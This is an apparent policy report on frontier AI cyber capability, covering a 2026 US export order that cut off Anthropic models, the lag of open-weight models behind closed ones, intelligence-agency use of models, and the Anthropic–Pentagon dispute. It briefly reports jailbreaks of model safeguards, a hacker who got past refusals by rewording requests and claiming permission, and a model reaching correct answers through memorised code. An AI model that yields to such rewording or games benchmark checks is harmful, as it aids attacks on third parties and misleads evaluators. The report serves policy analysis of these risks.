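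Speed also matters because a patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. An agency that enters a ministry's network during those 74 days can steal passwords and set up other ways back in. It may still be reading the ministry's messages long after every computer has the patch.

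## What happens to countries whose access can be cut off?

Countries that depend on American AI models can lose the strongest ones within hours, and may then have to negotiate with the US government as well as the developer to get them back. This happened in June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order lasted 18 days and left other models available, so the immediate damage was probably small. But it showed allied governments that the US can cut off their access to the best tools for defending their networks.

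### The June export order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5, the public version, and approved its release. That Friday, a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

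Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter, which Reuters saw, that the reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

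The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that the administration imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published evidence against it.

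No published cyber threshold triggered the order. The president had called for a classified threshold ten days before the order, but it was not due until August. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the department had long not counted foreigners' remote use of American software as an export unless code or technology was transferred. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government. Anthropic chose to cooperate instead, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). If the developer obeys within hours, legal doubts offer a foreign government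 little protection, because a court needs months to rule.

### How allies lost access and regained it

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Project Glasswing. Within two weeks ENISA had lost its access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some American early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview during the ban.

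The order made no exception for close allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Britain's prime minister asked the White House for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU also had to negotiate with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

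Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, and all of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.
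- On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on rules for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic discussed its foreign partners with the government.

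The EU was therefore still asking for Mythos after the ban had ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman saying that the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, in the meantime. GPT-5.5-Cyber made the loss less serious, but it also came from an American company. On the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

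Access can also shrink without an export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September but did not give it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier versions, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have the new model either. Neither report shows that the US government asked for this, but a company's decision to withhold access may affect a country as much as a government's would.

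### Is a frontier model a chokepoint?

Woodward and Rogoyski explain the June order with a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. Global networks tend to develop hubs that almost everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off a rival (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, a company that carries payment messages between most of the world's banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure, and the United States has used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money.

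Much of this applies to AI models. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and companies in those two countries made all 50 of the top-ranked models. A customer who switches from one leading American developer to another remains under the same government's control.

Relying on a foreign hosted model can also expose a country to surveillance, which is known as the panopticon effect. A foreign ministry that asks the model to check its software may reveal its code and unrepaired flaws to the developer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. There is no public evidence that American officials have used such data to spy on allies, but a foreign government can't rule it out by reading the developer's terms.

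The theory fits less well in other respects. A country can't replace SWIFT alone, because a bank needs the system that other banks use. But a model works just as well if nobody else has it, so a country that can run a good enough model on its own computers no longer needs the hub. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people get around any single point of control. It cites better algorithms and the grey market, which have weakened American limits on chips. So control over models gives a state power mainly while its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

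The June order was also poorly suited to coercion. Coercion normally involves a demand, and Washington demanded nothing from the allies it cut off. The order also cut off American companies and parts of the NSA. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis from the privacy profession's main association, concludes that the order was probably a disputed safety measure and that it reached Europeans because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The public evidence supports this reading better than the view that the order was a deliberate attack on Europe.

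Later restrictions could be more selective. Lutnick's list separated approved organisations from everyone else, and Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' nationality. A future order could use an approval list and nationality information to exclude one country without affecting the others.

### Power without an attack

A state that controls access to defensive tools can influence other countries without hacking anybody. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 serious flaws in their government software. Their engineers can repair ten a day with the best AI model and two a day without it. One country gets the model immediately and the other has to wait 90 days. After 90 days, the first country has 100 flaws left and the second has 820. The second country will be much easier for criminals and hostile states to attack. The state that controls the model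 can also offer to end the wait in return for something it wants.

Governments already make concessions to the United States for access to other parts of the AI industry. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership that includes a huge data-centre campus. Similarly, a government that wanted access to Mythos might agree to buy American equipment or drop a regulation. The EU has said that its laws are not up for negotiation, but it joined an American-led plan for AI supply chains in late June, while the United States was still restricting the EU's access to the models.

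The controlling state may also gain if it has a large intelligence agency, because the agency can exploit software flaws that an ally can't find, as criminals can. This could happen without the United States planning it. It may matter less among the Five Eyes countries because they share so much intelligence.

The power to cut off access has limits, because allies still receive the fixes that American companies make to widely used products. Access matters mostly for securing locally written software and the way each organisation has set up its systems. Many security experts also doubted that Mythos was unique, and nobody appears to have linked a successful attack to the June ban. The leverage would be much greater if a cutoff lasted longer or if one country's models moved further ahead.

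### The American case for limits

The strongest argument for restricting foreign access is that hostile states have already used American models for hacking. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent to run most of an espionage campaign. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, a group like this could get Mythos-level abilities through an ordinary account. Officials who waited for proof of a successful attack might act too late.

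Theft is another concern. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal, reports fears in Washington that adversaries might steal model weights or place insiders at AI companies. Every new partner also raises the risk of a leak like the one through a contractor in April.

These are good reasons to vet users and protect the weights, but nationality is a poor test for either. The order shut out ENISA, whose identity nobody doubted, while a Chinese intelligence officer could try to use a false American identity. A ban on foreign customers also does little to prevent theft of the weights, since customers never receive them. Rozenshtein adds that a control on the weights would mostly affect foreign employees, some of whom may be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic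 models* (2026) quotes a critic who said the controls restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their own systems.

The restriction may also hurt the United States. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warned that allies and customers who can't predict their access will make plans that don't depend on American models. This would reduce American companies' income and, eventually, American leverage. President Trump seemed unworried. He told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way.

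### China's position

The Chinese government objects to this kind of control in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the foreign ministry in October 2023, opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers or disrupt AI supply chains. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The document predates the June order by almost three years and was aimed mostly at American limits on chips.

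China has an obvious interest in the position of countries whose access to American models can be cut off. It is the main target of American controls, and its free models look more attractive when access to American ones is insecure. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies who discuss AI safety still concentrate on practical matters such as chip restrictions and content rules.

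China may not follow the principle itself. Compliance Week argues that China has had a system for approving models since 2023 and would need only a few additions to decide who abroad may receive them. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might do this if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country that had replaced American models with Chinese ones would then still depend on a foreign government for access.

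### What dependent countries can do

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. AI already helps security teams investigate incidents in minutes instead of hours. In July 2025, a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Attackers will keep their access through stolen accounts and open-weight models, so a country that loses the best models faces much the same attacks with worse defences.

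Few countries can avoid this risk by building their own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about five. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a combination of cheaper measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Agreements with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends | The controlling state may break its promise in a crisis |
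| Local hosting | Computers under national control that run models for government and critical infrastructure, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Most of the chips are American designs |
| Open-weight models | Locally stored copies that no foreign government can switch off | They trail the best closed models, and their makers may not release the next version |
| Pooled regional capacity | Shared data centres, such as the four or five that the EU plans with about 100,000 chips each | The chips are imported, and European power is expensive |

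Running a model is far cheaper than training one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips to run it. Sixty-four chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip implied by the large cluster. A government would need many such sets to serve all its agencies, but even a small country could afford a few for its cyber-defence team.

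Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to practise switching to their local model before they need it. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells the country's security agencies to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Access guarantees would help most if allies had something to offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures those chips. A government with nothing comparable would do better bargaining as part of a group. But guarantees may never be fully convincing. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo,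 despite decades of alliance with the United States.

One objection is that export controls on software fail, as they did for encryption in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the controls may fail, but point out that they could fail slowly. A country without the best models for a year would still be more exposed during that year.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether AI's hacking ability might level off, which would let cheaper models catch up. In British tests from March, no public model completed a simulated attack on a company. But they also cite results published in July for a similar simulation, which the strongest closed models completed in six or seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one. They think it is unwise to plan for a plateau, because recent forecasts of one have repeatedly been premature.

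Woodward and Rogoyski argue against treating June as an exception, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 and Britain's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 support their argument, though neither involved an export order. NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes dialogue with China, reports that lawmakers and regulators are still considering limits on foreign access.

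Their own evidence suggests that the danger is still mostly in the future. They think a country with little money should pay to fix basic security failures before it spends anything on training models, because most successful intrusions still exploit those failures. These fixes help less against flaws that have no patch.

Open-weight models are the most practical safeguard for countries that can't rely on a promise from Washington, but American policy can affect them too. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly supported open models, arguing that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', while OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns with officials about the Chinese models. If Washington pressed its allies to adopt similar restrictions, those allies could lose access to new Chinese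 models as well as American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights while they can still download them legally.

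## How long does withholding keep the capability in few hands?

Withholding kept the capability of Mythos Preview in few hands for about five months. Anthropic gave the model to its partners on 7 April 2026. On 28 August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without human help, though probably less reliably. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models. An agency that gets each new model early can therefore stay ahead for years, even if the rest of the world matches each one within months.

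### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results on 23 July.

Kimi K3 scored 32% when UK AISI / CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which Astra later scored 100%. The best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had scored 24%. Kimi K3 earned all its points for partial progress and never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

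The gap was narrower on AISI's 32-step company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better measure.

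The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most these models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the closed models block much of this work, so for a criminal with an ordinary account, the practical gap between them and Kimi K3 is smaller than the gap in scores.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks, which GLM-5.2 often failed to do. But it had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest set of challenges.

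### Measuring the lag in months

AISI uses such scores to estimate the lag in months by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and comparing their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulated networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

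The research group Epoch AI uses an index instead. It gives every model a capability, C, and every test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula that connects them:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1 and the model is ten points above the test, it should score about 73%. Epoch chooses the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. This lets it compare models tested on different tests, if the tests overlap enough. For the cyber version, Epoch added 34 hacking and security tests to its general collection.

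Epoch AI measures the lag by finding when the best closed models had the same score as today's best open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports this lag for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a shorter lag in general ability, about four months in May.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counted back from their newsletter of 23 October, that would be late March or April, about when Mythos Preview came out. Counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights would put it in late January or February, well before Mythos Preview.

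| Who measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests and methods, so the table doesn't show that the lag grew between June and October. All these estimates are rough. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Newer open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have narrowed the lag since October.

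A single figure also does not show how unevenly models improve. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, a question that Z.ai partly answered within weeks.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview reached partners |
|---|---|---|
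| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners | 0 |
| April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, which is close to an early version of Mythos Preview | Less than a month |
| 19 April | First press report that the NSA is using Mythos Preview | 12 |
| Early June | First press report that the NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations | About 60 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards on hacking | 63 |
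| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with limits on its cyber functions | 149 |

Within weeks, the public could use GPT-5.5, a model nearly comparable to Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview, but only through OpenAI, which could refuse requests and close accounts. Epoch explains that many people thought the two models were equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received was much better at building exploits. A roughly similar model that nobody could monitor or withdraw became available only in late August.

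KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on 14 August, because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The company published the weights two weeks after the announcement.

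Anthropic regards GLM-5.3 as one of the models it had expected to follow Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had an interest in showing that restricted release was justified. However, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had assessed.

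Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Anthropic had reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. If the scenarios had not changed, GLM-5.3 was still behind a model that Anthropic's partners had received in April.

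Z.ai's own figures also need careful reading. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch suspects that the best models are near the highest possible score on that test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but below both American models. In a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed. Closed models also use memorized code, so this doesn't necessarily distort their comparison with GLM-5.3, but it makes all of the models look better than they would on private software.

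### Theft, leaks and rival developers

Open release is the most visible way for a capability to spread. A rival state could also build its own model, steal a withheld one, or get what an agency has made with it.

A state that steals the weights gets the full capability immediately and has strong reasons to hide the theft. The developer would go on vetting customers while at least one rival already had the model. The size of the files gives some protection. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a closed model of that size used one byte per parameter, its files would take up 2.8 terabytes, and copying them over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 62 hours. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing such a transfer, but an employee could avoid the network by copying the files to a storage device.

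A rival can also copy a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both of which had many users. The researchers did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Withholding a model makes distillation harder, because a rival would need an approved partner's account to collect enough answers.

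China may also have better models than the ones its companies publish. The open-weight lag is based only on models anyone can download, so it is closer to an upper limit on China's lag than to an estimate of it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. American developers have unreleased models too, so the real gap between the countries could be larger or smaller than the public one.

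Agencies can also lose what they hold. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. On 14 April 2017 they released EternalBlue, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. The WannaCry attack used EternalBlue 28 days after the release, and the NotPetya attack used it 74 days after. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

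A leaked model would be harder to disable than a leaked exploit, but also harder to use. EternalBlue stopped working on any computer that had Microsoft's patch, whereas no patch can disable a model that keeps finding new flaws. But EternalBlue was ready to use, while a frontier model needs expensive chips and people who know what to ask of it. The risk of such a leak grows with the number of places that store the weights. If the NSA runs Mythos on its own classified networks, as press reports suggest, the safety of the weights depends on the NSA's security as well as Anthropic's. An agency could also lose the exploits it had built with the model, which a thief could use without the chips needed to run the model.

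### Is a lead of a few months worth having?

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He would put the effort into improving security instead of restricting models.

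Uren's main example is a young man in Ethiopia who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS studied the hacker's files and found that he often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total. The hacker got around this by rewording the requests and claiming to have permission. Uren thinks an open-weight model could now do the same work, so withholding the newest models would not stop a hacker like this.

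This is strong evidence about ordinary crime, which mostly depends on old flaws and careless victims, but weaker evidence about espionage. The Ethiopian hacker could attack whichever companies were easiest to enter, but an agency that wants to read one ministry's messages may need the best model available. A lead of a few months could also be enough for espionage, because an intruder who gets in during the lead can stay after it ends. The Chinese hackers whom Mandiant studied kept their access for 356 days on average, about two and a half times the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

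Suppose an agency uses its lead to enter 20 well-protected foreign networks, and the defenders then discover a tenth of the remaining intrusions each month. A year later, the agency would still be inside five or six of the networks (about 28%), and it would keep everything it had copied from the others. These figures are illustrative, and no public account shows that the NSA has used Mythos in this way. If the agency could have entered some of the networks with its older methods, the lead would account for fewer than 20 of the intrusions.

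Each model's own advantage soon disappears, but the leader can also stay ahead by moving on to newer models. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were available, Anthropic's partners had moved on to Mythos 5, and Astra's public release was six days away. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of six to seven months means that the leader's models can complete tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. The leader keeps this advantage while the lag lasts.

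Defenders can use the same months to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which organisations with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capability spreads without safeguards. This helps only if fixes reach users in time. In October, Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Mozilla is one of the best-prepared software makers, so the risk is probably greater for slower ones.

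The same month brought so many disclosures of serious flaws that some specialists called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and he also thinks that more people and money are now going into repairs. The disclosures came about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that open-weight models caused them. More disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws.

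The two views therefore concern different groups. Uren is right that withholding a model for a few months won't keep ordinary criminals from capable models for long. But those months can be valuable to an agency with a list of targets, and to a software maker that can repair its products quickly.

### Why open weights do not equalise power

Open weights give a criminal, a small country and a major intelligence agency the same files. What each can do with them depends first on computing power. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks on ExploitGym, a large set of known flaws, with two hours for each task and 130 with six. How the agents are organised also matters. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while a coordinated group found 266,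 using about four times as much computation.

Cheap models also help people with small budgets. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told CyberScoop that these models sometimes overtake the leading ones because users can afford to run them for longer. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, although it usually got less far.

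Repeated attempts are much more useful for finding flaws in software than for breaking into a live network. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Nobody else sees the failures when someone is searching a program for flaws on their own computer, but the first failed attack on a ministry's network might set off an alarm. A rich agency can reduce this risk by practising on a copy of the network, if its spies have found out what the network contains.

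Staff account for much of the remaining difference. The Ethiopian hacker edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks, so the investigators learned his full name and education. The models had given him skills he lacked, but not the habits of a professional intelligence service. Uren also notes that open-weight models already speed up experts' work, though they can't yet run whole campaigns on request. An agency with hundreds of experts can therefore benefit from a model before most criminals can.

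An agency running an open-weight model can also avoid the monitoring that exposed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

Countries with skilled hackers but no access to Mythos or Astra probably gain most from an open release. It brings them closer to the United States in cyber capability and gives their defenders a model that nobody can switch off. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving those tools to a few closed-model companies.

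The people whom governments spy on gain much less. A dissident can legally download GLM-5.3 in many countries, but running it takes at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than an ordinary laptop has. The police can buy the hardware and can also order a telephone company to hand over the dissident's records.

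## How could release decisions take account of state use?

Before releasing a model, a developer could assess what an intelligence agency would gain from it. The developer could also publish which agencies have the model and for what purpose. Governments could separate the staff who test a model from the staff who hack with it, and limit how long one agency has it before others do. Hardly any such rules exist yet. Current limits come from company contracts, which mainly protect Americans, and from laws on government hacking, which regulate operations but not access to models.

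### What the contracts allow

In January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these terms in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the government. The dispute was over the two prohibitions, not offensive cyber operations.

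Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has already installed. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only through a leak or a whistleblower.

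OpenAI's usage policies prohibit malicious hacking and require the company's approval for national-security or intelligence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In an internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor.

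In early March, Sam Altman added that the agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and that covering them would require a contract amendment. This limit is more relevant to hacking than the other two because it depends on who uses the model. But OpenAI and the Pentagon could sign an amendment without the public hearing about it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

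American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

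On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company's products from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

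Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

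Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won in one. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She cited officials' continuing talks with the company about using Mythos as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage. She also blocked the ban on federal use and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

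The courts applied different definitions. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic argued it has no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

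On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

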